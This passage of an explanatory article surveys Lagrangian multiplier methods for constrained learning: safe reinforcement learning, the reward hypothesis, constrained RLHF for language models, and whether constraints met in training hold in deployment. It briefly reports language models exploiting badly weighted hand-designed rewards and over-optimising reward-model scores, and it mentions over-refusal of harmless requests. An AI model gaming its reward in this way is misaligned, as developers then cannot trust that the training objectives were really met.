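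Costs also varied widely around these averages. For the tuned weight on HalfCheetah, the cost averaged 284 with a standard deviation of 428, so some runs must have been far above the limit of 400. Spoor and colleagues ask whether developers should train with a stricter limit than the one they need.

The study supports Ramirez and colleagues on tuning. At a limit of 25, the best weight ranged from 0.73 on one task to 4.33 on another, even though Spoor and colleagues had rescaled the gradients to make weights comparable across tasks. But the study gives little support to the idea that an automatic multiplier guarantees the limit will be met.

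Smaller comparisons are also mixed. On a drone task in *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025), fixed weights tended either to do little to limit the cost or to sacrifice too much reward, and an adaptive weight gave a better compromise. Results were also sensitive to the fixed weight in *Sample-wise Constrained Learning via a Sequential Penalty Approach* (2026), where a weight of 10 barely enforced the requirement and 1,000 ruined accuracy. A penalty that grew during training worked in most settings.

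By contrast, *Posterior Inference in Latent Space for Scalable Constrained Black-box Optimization* (2025) reports that a fixed weight did at least as well as an adaptive one on two search problems. It attributes this to the adaptive weight reacting to noisy early estimates of how many candidates met the constraints. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares fixed and adaptive multipliers on the same trained network. In one driving task, the adaptive multiplier lowered the violation rate by 0.023 but also lowered the reward.

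### When a penalty is the better choice

Ramirez and colleagues limit their case for constraints to real requirements. If a quantity is a soft preference, or nobody can name a sensible threshold for it, a hard limit imposes an arbitrary cutoff. They also grant that a penalty is simple to use and often gives an adequate baseline after moderate tuning, but they argue that an acceptable compromise doesn't necessarily meet the requirement.

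Their criticism also leaves out penalties that apply only to the excess over a limit. Suppose the delivery robot loses 2 points for each unit of expected cost above 4. Choosing between Safe and Fast with a fair coin incurs no penalty, because its expected cost is exactly 4. Using Fast more often would gain 10 points per unit of added probability but lose 16, because it would add 8 units of excess. Any weight above 1.25 works for this kind of penalty, whereas an ordinary penalty needs a weight of exactly 1.25 and even then leaves a tie. In the cosine problem with a limit of 0.6, penalizing the excess puts the minimum at the right answer for any weight above 2.

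Standard reinforcement learning algorithms can't handle a penalty on the amount by which an average exceeds its limit, because that penalty doesn't split into one term per step. They can handle it when the limit applies at every step. *Should Service Requirements Be Scalarized or Constrained When Minimizing Costs?* (Chen, Mohorčič and colleagues, 2026) studied such a case, in which a controller heats and cools a building. It has to keep each room within a comfortable temperature range while spending as little as possible on energy and emissions. The study first compared a penalty on the excess with a hard constraint, using a controller that plans with a model of the building. The table shows how much worse the penalty scored than the constraint.

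| Weight on the excess | 30 training scenarios | 48 unseen buildings |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | equal | equal |
| 10,000 | 0.2% better | 3.9% worse |
| 3,000 | 7.5% worse | 379% worse |

A developer who tuned the weight on the training scenarios would pick 10,000, which is too low for some of the new buildings. The multiplier, which economists call the shadow price, varies with the building and the climate. A very high weight is safe everywhere, but it then has the same effect as the constraint.

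The constraint loses its advantage if comfort matters little. The official score gives comfort a weight of 0.6, about four times its shadow price. When Chen and colleagues rescored the same runs with a comfort weight of 0.006, the best penalty beat the constraint by 28 percent. A hard limit makes sense only if breaking it is worse than what is lost by meeting it, and the people who set the limit have to make that judgment.

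Chen and colleagues also trained neural policies with PPO. The fixed penalty's weight was well above the shadow price, so in theory the penalised and constrained problems had the same solution. Yet after 3 million steps, the policy trained with the fixed penalty had 13 times as much loss from discomfort as with a Lagrangian multiplier. They suspect that the penalty was too weak as a learning signal because all rooms shared a single reward. The multiplier climbed to 50 in one run and 61 in the other, so the Lagrangian runs in effect trained with a steadily growing penalty, and their policies still violated the threshold most of the time. A much larger fixed weight might have done as well as the multiplier, but they didn't test one.

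### Can one reward express every goal?

The computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis, which holds that every goal amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single number, the reward. If this is true, a constraint is never strictly necessary, because some reward expresses the same goal. In 2021 Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton went further and argued that maximising reward is enough to produce intelligence. *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021), a reply, disputes their view that one reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives.

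Constrained problems are hard to reconcile with the reward hypothesis, because even the optimal multipliers don't single out the right policy, as the tie between Safe and Fast showed. In *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, Szepesvári uses the term "scalarization fallacy" for the belief that they do.

He compares this to rock-paper-scissors. If Bob plays all three moves equally often, Alice does equally well whatever she plays, but Bob can exploit her unless she also plays them equally often. The right policy must likewise remain a good choice after the multipliers adjust to it.

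Szepesvári concludes that the hypothesis is limiting for such problems, but he doesn't want researchers to give up on single rewards. Lagrangian methods still train the policy on a single weighted reward, so good methods for maximizing one reward remain useful. He argues that the weights should adapt faster than the policy, the reverse of what most papers do. In his simulation with one state and two actions, the policy converged when the weights adapted quickly and kept oscillating when they adapted slowly.

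In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) treat a goal as a preference between probability distributions over histories. They prove that a single reward based only on the latest experience can express a goal if and only if the goal satisfies five axioms. Four are von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms of rational choice, and the fifth concerns how preferences carry over from one step to the next. Constrained goals can violate two of the first four.

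The delivery robot violates both. The independence axiom requires that anyone who prefers one option to another still prefers it when each is mixed equally with the same third option. With a limit of 4, the developer prefers Middle to Fast because Fast breaks the limit. But half Fast and half Safe stays within the limit and earns 5 points, while half Middle and half Safe earns only 2, so the developer now prefers the mix with Fast.

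The developer ranks the fair coin above Middle and Middle above Fast, so the continuity axiom requires some mixture of the coin and Fast to be exactly as good as Middle. No such mixture exists, because adding any amount of Fast to the coin breaks the limit.

One can take this as a flaw in the hypothesis or in constrained goals. Bowling and colleagues say only that constrained problems don't always fit their notion of a goal. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) leans toward blaming the hypothesis. It points out that a single reward can't express goals involving values that nobody can compare or trade off, and recommends openness to other ways of describing what an agent should do. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) proves that some tasks other than constrained problems also have no suitable reward of this kind, and gives efficient algorithms for checking whether one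 exists.

The reversal between Middle and Fast arises because the limit applies to an average, so whether Fast is acceptable depends on what the robot does in its other runs. A developer who finds that odd could instead impose a heavy penalty on each run that exceeds 4. This goal satisfies the classical axioms, but it lets the robot break the limit whenever the benefit outweighs the penalty, which a developer with a non-negotiable requirement wants to prevent.

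Even if a suitable reward exists for every safety requirement, somebody has to find it. Roy and colleagues point out that the hypothesis doesn't guarantee a reward simple enough for a person to write. The robot's developer can state a limit of 4 on the first day, but has to train several policies to learn that the matching weight is 1.25.

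## How well do these methods constrain language models?

Developers want language models to be helpful and harmless, but these aims often conflict. A model that refuses every request is harmless but useless. Since 2023, researchers have trained models for helpfulness under a limit on harm, using a multiplier to set the penalty for harm. *Alignment of Large Language Models with Constrained Learning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of setting this multiplier on a model with 7 billion parameters. The method that kept correcting the multiplier during training met six of seven safety targets, while the one that computed it before training met two.

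### Human feedback with a limit

The standard way to train a model for helpfulness is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers first fine-tune the model on example answers to produce a reference model. People then compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and a separate reward model learns to give the preferred answer a higher score. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to earn high scores. A whole answer counts as one action, so developers can mix policies by averaging the probabilities they assign to each answer, as with classifiers.

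The reward model is an imperfect guide to what people want, and a model that chases its scores too hard gets worse. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the reference model, the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. With a cost model $c$ that scores harm, the constrained problem is

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\bigl[r(x,y)\bigr] - \beta\, \mathbb{E}_x\bigl[\mathrm{KL}(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x))\bigr] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\bigl[c(x,y)\bigr] \le d,$$

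where $x$ is a prompt, $y$ an answer, $r$ the helpfulness score and β the strength of the penalty.

The limit $d$ must be set with care because scores learned from comparisons have no natural zero. Adding 10 to the cost of every answer to one prompt changes none of the comparisons, but it can change whether the model meets the limit. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, fix the zero by also asking annotators whether each answer is safe in all 14 categories of harm. Their cost model learns to give unsafe answers positive scores and safe answers negative ones. Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization*, require the average safety score (the cost with its sign reversed) to exceed the reference model's by at least a margin $b$, so any such shift cancels out.

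### Why the KL penalty helps

At the robot's correct price of 1.25, Safe, Fast and all their mixtures tied. The KL penalty breaks such ties, like the entropy bonus in Lu and colleagues' work. Let $s = r - \lambda(c - d)$ be the combined score, and define the policy

$$\pi_\lambda(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{s(x,y)/\beta}}{Z_\lambda(x)},$$

where $Z_\lambda(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms, solving for $s$ and substituting the result into the Lagrangian gives, for any policy π,

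$$L(\pi,\lambda) = \beta\,\mathbb{E}_x\bigl[\ln Z_\lambda(x)\bigr] - \beta\,\mathbb{E}_x\bigl[\mathrm{KL}(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_\lambda(\cdot \mid x))\bigr].$$

The first term doesn't depend on π. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only if the two distributions are the same. So $\pi_\lambda$ is the only best policy at price λ, and the dual function is $D(\lambda) = \beta\,\mathbb{E}_x[\ln Z_\lambda(x)]$. Its derivatives, which Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) give in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, are

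$$D'(\lambda) = d - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\lambda}[c], \qquad D''(\lambda) = \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_x\bigl[\mathrm{Var}_{\pi_\lambda}(c)\bigr].$$

The dual function's second derivative can't be negative, so the function is convex and the average of the constrained quantity never rises as λ increases. If some policy keeps that average strictly below the limit, the duality gap is zero and $\pi_\lambda$ solves the constrained problem at the λ that minimizes the dual function.

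A toy problem from *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2026) shows the effect. The problem has one prompt with two possible answers, called bold and mild here. The bold answer earns 1 and the mild one 0, but at most 30 percent of answers may be bold. The reference model already gives the bold answer 30 percent of the time, so it is the best policy. With a Lagrange multiplier of λ on the constraint, the odds of a bold answer are $\tfrac{3}{7}e^{(1-\lambda)/\beta}$, so the correct multiplier is 1. The table gives the share of bold answers.

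| λ | No KL penalty | β = 0.05 | β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 76% |
| 0.9 | 100% | 76% | 34% |
| 1 | any share | 30% | 30% |
| 1.1 | 0% | 5% | 26% |
| 2 | 0% | 0% | 5% |

When the penalty is weak, the model changes smoothly but steeply with the multiplier λ, so a λ that is off by a tenth can still produce a very different model.

All of this holds for arbitrary distributions over answers. With a real model, nobody can compute $Z_\lambda(x)$ exactly, because it sums over every possible answer. The network also may not be able to represent $\pi_\lambda$. The designs that follow differ mainly in how they handle these two problems.

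### Training the model and the price together

In Safe RLHF, Dai and colleagues approximate the best policy with a few steps of PPO and then update λ. They wanted every answer to have a cost of at most zero. Because that is hard to enforce with reinforcement learning, they limited the average cost instead, which lets a very safe answer offset a harmful one.

Dai and colleagues started from Alpaca-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and ran the procedure three times. In each round, they collected new human labels and trained new reward and cost models. From the second round on, they also attacked the model to find prompts that still led to harmful answers. Human evaluators judged the final model both more helpful and less harmful than the original. The new data probably explain part of the improvement, but the researchers also report that the changing multiplier balanced helpfulness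 and harmlessness better than a fixed weight did.

*Safe RLHF-V* (2025), which extends the method to models that also take images, updates the logarithm of λ:

$$\ln\lambda_{k+1} = \ln\lambda_k + \alpha\,\lambda_k\,\bigl(J_c(\pi_k) - d\bigr).$$

This update resembles multiplicative weights, except for the extra factor $\lambda_k$, which makes small multipliers change slowly. With an α of 0.1 and an excess of 4, a multiplier of 1 grows by 49 percent in one update, while a multiplier of 0.01 grows by 0.4 percent. If λ has fallen towards zero while the model was well within its limit, λ will rise slowly when the model becomes less safe.

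*BSO* (2026) describes the Safe RLHF pipeline as complex and compute-intensive, because it needs several rounds of model training as well as reinforcement learning. The policy and the multiplier can also oscillate, as in other simultaneous methods. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) goes back to a fixed penalty.

### Computing the price before training

Huang and colleagues avoid the repeated updates. $Z_\lambda(x)$ is an average over the reference model's answers, so a developer can sample answers from that model, score them once and minimise the dual function on the stored scores without any training. In their illustration, with 128 answers to each of 1,000 prompts, simple gradient steps quickly found the best λ. The developer then trains the model once with λ fixed, as in ordinary RLHF. If the limit changes, the developer can find the new λ from the same scores but has to train the model again.

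This shortcut wasn't available in the robot example, where every new multiplier required another call to the oracle. But the estimate of λ may be poor. At a β of 0.1, a one-point difference in score changes the odds between two answers by a factor of about 22,000, so an estimate from a hundred samples depends almost entirely on the one or two highest-scoring answers to each prompt. The trained network may also end up far from $\pi_\lambda$, and the method includes no check for this.

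### Correcting the price between rounds

CAID (Constrained Alignment via Iterative Dualization) adds this check. After each round of training, Zhang and colleagues sample answers from the new model and use their average safety score to update λ. CAID is the subgradient method with a language model as the oracle's output.

In theory, each round trains the model until it maximises the Lagrangian. In the experiments, each round made one pass through the data with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reinforcement learning stage. The combined score determined which answer in each pair was probably better. The first λ came from the one-shot method.

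Zhang and colleagues bound the duality gap by the parametrisation gap ν, which here also covers errors in matching a policy's KL penalty. Suppose all scores, including the distance from the limit, are at most $M$ in size, and the network can meet the limit by more than $M\nu$. With one constraint,

$$0 \;\le\; D_\theta^* - P_\theta^* \;\le\; (M + \beta + M\lambda_\nu)\,\nu,$$

where $P_\theta^*$ is the best value the network can reach within the limit, $D_\theta^*$ is the lowest value of its dual function, and $\lambda_\nu$ is the best multiplier for a limit tightened by $M\nu$. This is close to Paternain and colleagues' bound for reinforcement learning.

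A small duality gap doesn't ensure that the trained model meets its limit, so Zhang and colleagues also bound how far its average safety score can be from that of the ideal policy:

$$\text{CAID: } \; 2\sqrt{\Bigl(L + \frac{L^2}{\mu}\Bigr)(M + \beta + M\lambda_\theta)\,\nu} \qquad\qquad \text{one-shot: } \; \sqrt{2L\,(M + \beta + M\lambda^*)\,\nu}$$

Here $L$ is an upper limit on the curvature of the ideal dual function, μ is its curvature at the optimum, and $\lambda_\theta$ and $\lambda^*$ are the best multipliers for the network and for arbitrary distributions, respectively. As in Elenter and colleagues' result for supervised learning, the error shrinks only with the square root of ν.

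The one-shot method guarantees a small error only if ν is very small. If $M$ is 30, β is 0.1, the multiplier is 1 and safety scores have a standard deviation of 5 points, then $L$ is at least 250. Guaranteeing an error of at most one point then requires a ν of about 0.00003, measured over whole answers.

CAID's bound is at least twice as large as the one-shot bound when the multipliers are similar, because $L$ can't be smaller than μ. So the theory gives no reason to prefer CAID. But it assumes that each method has found its best λ and fully maximised the Lagrangian. A real training run does neither, and CAID can detect the resulting error and adjust.

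The experiments support this explanation. Both methods trained Alpaca-7B for four passes on PKU-SafeRLHF-30K, a dataset of human preferences with safety labels. The table shows how much each method raised the average scores above the original model's.

| Required safety gain | Safety gain, CAID | Safety gain, one-shot | Helpfulness gain, CAID | Helpfulness gain, one-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.47 | 0.35 | 9.27 | 7.33 |
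| 4 | 3.47 | 1.88 | 9.27 | 7.48 |
| 5 | 5.76 | 2.29 | 9.77 | 7.25 |
| 6 | 6.15 | 5.23 | 8.85 | 8.43 |
| 7 | 7.14 | 6.50 | 8.63 | 6.93 |
| 8 | 8.73 | 9.29 | 7.04 | 4.39 |
| 9 | 11.42 | 9.57 | 6.88 | 4.27 |

CAID met every target except 4, while the one-shot method met only the two highest. CAID was also more helpful at every target. It was less precise at a target of 9, where it overshot by 2.4 points and the one-shot method by 0.6. CAID's results for targets of 3 and 4 are identical, including the confidence intervals, so they may come from the same model or from a copying error.

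The corrections added about 150 minutes to each training run, for a total of about 6 hours on eight graphics processors. Most of the extra time went into generating and scoring 64 answers to each of 600 prompts between rounds.

Zhang and colleagues also trained LLaMA2-7B to be helpful while constraining both harmlessness and humour. Most results they report are close to the targets, but some are not. When the targets were gains of 0.3 in harmlessness and 1.2 in humour, the model reached 0.18 and 0.94. Stricter targets reduced the gain in helpfulness, from 1.11 when both targets were 0.2 to −0.02 when both were 1.

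### Optimistic updates

Li and colleagues return to updating the policy and the price together, but try to prevent the oscillation. In each round, their algorithm takes a trial step for both, using information from the previous round. It then goes back to where the round began and takes the real step, using the policy and price that the trial step reached.

For arbitrary distributions over answers, the last policy provably converges to the optimum. The KL divergence between the optimal and the current policy, plus the squared error in λ, stays below a bound that shrinks by a constant factor per round. The proof assumes that some policy meets the limits with room to spare, that scores are bounded, and that the reference model gives every possible answer at least a fixed probability $p_{\min}$.

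For neural networks, the last policy is guaranteed only to be near the optimum. This result requires that some setting of the weights meets the limits with some margin, that log-probabilities change gradually with the weights, and that each update has at most a small error. The remaining distance from the optimum depends on $p_{\min}$, the smallest probability of any answer. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about $10^{450}$ answers of 100 tokens, so $p_{\min}$ can't be larger than $10^{-450}$ for a language model with that vocabulary. The guarantee may therefore allow too much error to be useful.

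In the problem with bold and mild answers, ordinary updates with a step size of 0.6 failed to converge, while optimistic updates reached the solution. The ordinary updates fail here because the steps are large. If $x$ is the error in the log-odds of a bold answer, then for very small steps

$$\ddot{x} + \beta\,\dot{x} + 0.21\,x = 0,$$

where 0.21 is 0.3 × 0.7. This is again a weight on a spring, and the KL penalty provides the friction. Near the solution, ordinary updates settle if both step sizes are below β/0.21, or about 0.24. Optimism allows larger steps, which matters because nobody knows the safe step size for a real model.

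Li and colleagues tested the idea on Alpaca-7B with the same preference data. They trained the policy with PPO-style updates and replaced the gradient $g_t$ for $\ln\lambda$ with the optimistic gradient $2g_t - g_{t-1}$. Since this equals $g_t + (g_t - g_{t-1})$, it is PI control of $\ln\lambda$ with equal gains. They chose large step sizes to make the standard method unstable. The optimistic version met the safety limit with a competitive reward, while the standard version ended up less safe. This is evidence that optimistic updates tolerate bad settings, but a well-tuned standard method might do just as well.

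### Requirements other than harmlessness

*ConstrainedSQL* (Chen, Pham and colleagues, 2025) trains models to turn questions into database queries. The reward is 1 if a query returns the correct result and 0 otherwise. At least 95 percent of answers must also meet each of five further requirements, such as having the right format and containing a query that runs. Earlier systems added up such criteria with weights chosen by hand, and models could exploit badly chosen weights. *ConstrainedSQL* gives each requirement its own multiplier, which is updated after every policy step, as in Safe RLHF.

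The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Coder models with 3 and 7 billion parameters on 5,000 examples. They also reran the main baseline, SQL-R1, a system with a hand-designed reward. The table gives the percentage of correct results on the Spider and BIRD benchmarks.

| Model size and benchmark | ConstrainedSQL | SQL-R1, rerun | SQL-R1, original report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, Spider development set | 82.0 | 79.3 | 78.1 |
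| 3B, Spider test set | 81.3 | 79.7 | 78.9 |
| 3B, BIRD | 55.0 | 51.3 | 54.6 |
| 7B, Spider development set | 85.2 | 83.3 | 84.5 |
| 7B, Spider test set | 86.7 | 83.2 | 86.1 |
| 7B, BIRD | 61.9 | 60.9 | 63.1 |

ConstrainedSQL beat the rerun in every case and the original figures in five of six, though some margins are below one point. The two systems differ in their criteria and in how they combine them, so the gain may not come from the multipliers.

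A developer can also make safety the objective and usefulness the constraint. A steering vector, added to a model's internal activations to change its behaviour, can make the model less safe as a side effect. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) adjusts such vectors to restore safety, using one multiplier to preserve the intended effect and another to limit refusals of harmless requests. The multipliers typically stabilised, and the adjusted vectors came close to meeting both constraints.

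Multiplier methods also have competitive alternatives for language models. *Beyond Average Safety* (2026) fine-tunes models under limits on harm and compares its main method, which is designed to stay within the limit throughout training, with a primal-dual variant, which uses multipliers. The two were about equally useful on three tasks, but the main method caused less harm on two of them.

### Multipliers without training

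A developer can also leave the model unchanged and use the multiplier to choose among its answers. LARA, a method from Chittepu and colleagues, samples answers from the reference model for a small set of prompts and finds the multiplier λ by binary search, which works because the average cost never rises as λ increases. For each new prompt, the system then generates several answers and returns the one with the highest $r - \lambda c$, a procedure called Best-of-N.

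On Llama-3.2-3B, the calibrated λ was 0.6. Smaller values let the average cost exceed the limit, and larger ones reduced helpfulness more than necessary. Qwen-2.5-3B showed the same pattern, and the calibrated λ also met the limit in a check on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The theory can't explain why the calibration works this well, because the formula for λ contains β but not the number of answers to choose from, even though choosing from 64 answers lowers the average cost more than choosing from 4.

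The guarantee for small calibration sets is also weak. Even if β, the largest λ and the bounds on both scores are all 1, reducing the error term for sampled answers to 0.1 would take about 240 million answers per prompt.

Chittepu and colleagues compared LARA with other methods on 1,024 prompts. Best-of-N with the calibrated λ gave the best balance among the methods that leave the model unchanged, but a model fine-tuned with Safe RLHF did better. When GPT-4o-mini replaced the learned scoring models as judge, changing λ, even to zero, made little difference to Best-of-N. Chittepu and colleagues attribute this to the judge, whose ratings for helpfulness and harmlessness had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the scoring models. The result could also mean that λ mostly affects what the scoring models measure, and learned safety scores can be wrong.

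SITAlign, the method in *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025), computes new multipliers for every token the model generates. A full search for them would take too long, so it uses a quadratic approximation of the dual function around λ = 0. On PKU-SafeRLHF prompts with a harmlessness threshold, its win-or-tie rate for helpfulness, as judged by GPT-4, was 22.3 percent higher than that of an earlier method with weighted objectives.

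A quadratic approximation of the dual function can fail badly if the KL penalty is weak. In the example with the bold and mild answers, where the correct multiplier is 1, an approximation at zero gives 1.26 with a β of 0.5 but about 7 million with a β of 0.05. When the multiplier is zero, the policy with the weaker penalty almost always gives the bold answer, so the dual function is nearly a straight line there and its curvature is little help in finding the minimum.

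### The size of the models tested

Researchers tested Safe RLHF, CAID, optimistic updates, ConstrainedSQL and LARA on language models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, far fewer than the largest commercial models have. University researchers did most of this work, with some co-authors at IBM Research and Amazon. The experiments in *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which include constrained RLHF, ran on a single consumer graphics card. Zhang and colleagues say that CAID still needs tests on large models and under complex constraints. These studies don't show whether any AI company uses such constraints to train the models it sells.

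## Does a constraint met in training hold in deployment?

Operations researchers usually treat the numbers in a constraint as known, such as the width of a paper mill's rolls. An AI developer has to estimate the quantity being constrained from a finite number of the policy's runs, often in a simulator and sometimes with another neural network scoring them. Training adjusts the multiplier using only these estimates, so a policy can meet its limit in training and exceed it in deployment.

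### Limits measured on a sample

Suppose a developer compares 100 policies under a cost limit of 4. All of them have a true cost of 5, and each estimate has a standard error of 1. About 16 policies will appear to meet the limit by luck, and the developer will choose one of those. If the developer measures the 16 again on new runs, only two or three will appear to meet the limit a second time.

Chamon and Ribeiro (2020), in *Probably Approximately Correct Constrained Learning*, calculate how much data prevents such errors in supervised learning. They want training to find, with probability at least $1-\delta$, a model that misses the best objective and each average limit by at most ε. It is enough to have

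$$N \ge C\,\frac{d + \log(1/\delta)}{\epsilon^2}$$

examples for the objective and for each constraint. Here $C$ is a fixed constant and $d$ is the VC dimension, the largest number of examples that the class of models can label in every possible way. A larger $d$ gives training more chances to find a model that looks good only on the sample.

The same formula applies without constraints, so adding one doesn't greatly increase the data needed. But even without a constraint, a class with a VC dimension of 1,000 would need about 10 million examples for an error of one percentage point if $C$ were 1. Large networks can have far higher VC dimensions, and the formula then gives little guidance about realistic datasets.

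The formula also assumes that the developer can solve the constrained problem on the sample, which is hard for a neural network. Chamon and Ribeiro therefore analyse the dual problem. This adds an error to the objective of

$$\epsilon_0 = (1 + \text{sum of the multipliers}) \, M\nu,$$

where ν again measures how closely the network can match an arbitrary prediction function, and $M$ limits how fast the losses change with the predictions. The multipliers are those for slightly stricter limits. More data doesn't reduce this error, and demanding requirements increase it because they have large multipliers. *AL-CoLe* proves a guarantee without it for the augmented Lagrangian, but assumes that the duality gap is zero on the sample too.

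In one of Chamon and Ribeiro's tests, a small network predicted whether people had high incomes. Trained without constraints, the network changed its prediction for about 8 percent of the people in the test set when their recorded gender was reversed. Training it with a constraint on every example reduced that to less than 1 percent.

### A second dataset for the multipliers

In *Training Well-Generalizing Classifiers for Fairness Metrics and Other Data-Dependent Constraints* (2018), Cotter, Gupta and colleagues split the data in two. They train the network on the first half and adjust the multipliers in response to violations on the second. The network can still memorise the first half, but this can't mask a violation, because the multipliers depend on examples it hasn't trained on.

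For one version of the method, the gap between a constraint's value on the second dataset and its true value is, with probability $1-\delta$, below

$$B\sqrt{\frac{m \ln(10\tilde B/\epsilon) + \ln(2m/\delta)}{2n}},$$

where $m$ is the number of constraints, $n$ the size of the second dataset, $B$ the range of the constraint values, $\tilde B$ an upper limit on the losses used in training, and ε the accuracy of the optimisation. The complexity of the network doesn't appear. With three constraints, 10,000 examples, both ranges equal to 1, an ε of 0.01 and 95 percent confidence, the gap is at most 3.6 percentage points. Reducing it to one point takes about 128,000 examples.

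The experiments used a simpler algorithm without this guarantee. The table shows averages over 100 runs on test data. The violation is the number of percentage points by which a model misses its worst constraint.

| Dataset | Violation, no constraints | Violation, one dataset | Violation, two datasets | Error, one dataset | Error, two datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communities and Crime | 30.0 | 2.2 | none | 17.3% | 19.9% |
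| Businesses | 27.8 | 7.3 | 7.2 | 22.2% | 22.1% |
| Adult | 7.5 | 1.1 | 0.5 | 15.6% | 16.9% |
| COMPAS | 4.6 | 3.8 | 0.4 | 35.3% | 37.8% |

On COMPAS, the ordinary method met every constraint in training but was hardly better at meeting them on new people than a network trained without constraints. Using the second dataset removed most of the violation but added 2.5 points of error, probably in part because the network learned from only half as many examples. It gave no benefit on the business task, where neither method met all the constraints even in training. Cotter and colleagues chose larger networks than the Adult and COMPAS tasks required so that the networks would overfit. The benefit may be smaller for a model that fits its data less closely.

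### Rare disasters

Even when average cost is measured perfectly and meets the limit, a few runs can be disastrous. If a robot has a cost of 400 in 1 percent of its runs and no cost in the others, its expected cost is 4, exactly at the limit. The table compares this robot with one that has a cost of 4 in every run and one that is equally likely to have a cost of 8 or no cost.

| Measure | 4 in every run | 8 in half of runs | 400 in 1% of runs |
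|---|---|---|---|
| Average cost | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Share of runs above 10 | 0% | 0% | 1% |
| Average cost of the worst 5% of runs | 4 | 8 | 80 |
| Average cost of the worst 1% of runs | 4 | 8 | 400 |

A chance constraint limits the share of runs above a threshold. It is easy to explain, but it doesn't limit how far above the threshold those runs go. All three robots satisfy a rule that at most 1 percent of runs may exceed 10, and the third would still satisfy it if its disasters reached 40,000.

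Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the average cost of the worst runs, so it takes the size of a disaster into account. For the worst share α of runs, it equals

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha = \min_z \Bigl\{ z + \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[\max(0,\; C - z)\bigr] \Bigr\},$$

where $C$ is the cost of a run. For the third robot and an α of 5 percent, the minimum is at $z = 0$, which gives 4/0.05 = 80. A limit of 20 on this measure would reject the third robot and accept the other two.

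The Lagrangian method can handle both measures if the policy's input includes the running total of cost. For a chance constraint, the developer adds a penalty of one unit at the end of every run whose total exceeded the threshold. For CVaR, the penalty is the total's excess over $z$, and training adjusts $z$ as well. Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues developed actor-critic algorithms that use multipliers to enforce these two kinds of constraint.

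Rare events remain hard to measure, however. If the developer updates the multiplier after every 20 runs, the third robot will have no disasters in 82 percent of those batches, so its multiplier falls most of the time. A final test of 100 runs would miss the problem 37 percent of the time. Ruling out a 1 percent disaster rate with 95 percent confidence takes about 300 runs without a disaster. A developer can also test for a requirement before release and hold back any system that fails.

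### A price for every state

A stricter approach is to require safety in every state. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning*, define $F(x)$ as the discounted number of unsafe states the policy will visit starting from state $x$, and require it to be zero for every possible starting state. With a single multiplier for all these constraints, policies tend to be too cautious in safe places and still unsafe in dangerous ones. A robot can be in infinitely many states, too many to store a multiplier for each, so a neural network computes the multiplier from the state.

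An earlier multiplier network, trained by the usual gradient steps, oscillated badly. A network can't change its output for one state without affecting others. A higher price inside an obstacle can spill over into the safe area around it, and once the policy stops visiting a dangerous area, the network may forget the price there. Zhang and colleagues instead calculate what the new price should be,

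$$\lambda_{\text{target}}(x) = \max\{0,\; \lambda(x) + \rho F(x)\},$$

and train the network to reproduce it. They also add the augmented Lagrangian's penalty, with strength ρ, to damp the policy's oscillations.

On eight simulated tasks, the method gave the best overall balance of reward and cost among the algorithms tested, and it oscillated less than a version trained with gradient steps. The convergence proof is less informative for neural policies because it assumes that the networks are exact and that reward is a concave function of the policy, which it wasn't in the two-door example.

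The experiments also relaxed the constraint to allow $F$ up to 0.1, because a strict limit of zero made the policies too cautious. A state can satisfy the relaxed constraint even though the robot has a 10 percent chance of being unsafe at the next step, so the constraint still involves some averaging within each state.

In supervised learning, the corresponding rule is that a model must meet its limit on almost every example, with one multiplier per example. Boero, Hounie and colleagues (2026) show in *Everywhere Learning* that the usual condition for learning from a sample, that sample averages are close to true averages for all models at once, isn't enough for this rule. Suppose one input in 10,000 makes the task much harder. A training set of 1,000 examples has about a 90 percent chance of containing no such input. The trained model then meets every constraint in training, and its results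 look better than any model could achieve if it also had to meet the limit on the hard inputs.

Large multipliers indicate where a constraint met in training may fail in deployment. An example's multiplier is large if its constraint greatly affects the optimum relative to how often such examples occur. Boero and colleagues therefore cap the multipliers, which is equivalent to letting the model exceed individual limits for a fixed penalty per unit of excess. The model no longer meets the limits on a few of the hardest examples, but its results on the sample better predict its results on new data. On a classification problem involving AI coding agents, training with a limit on every example reduced the largest losses and improved performance uniformly across data sources.

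Prices alone can't guarantee that every run stays within a budget. *Lagrangian or Lyapunov?* (Jeong, Ko and Hong, 2026) studies mobile networks in which each base station has an energy budget and each user may switch stations only a limited number of times. Its system blocks any action that would exceed the remaining budget, while the learned prices affect how evenly the network uses the budgets over time. Blocking works because the system can calculate in advance how much of a budget each action will use, and there is always an alternative that uses none, such as leaving a station off. A delivery robot can't predict which turn will lead to a near miss, and stopping may not prevent one.

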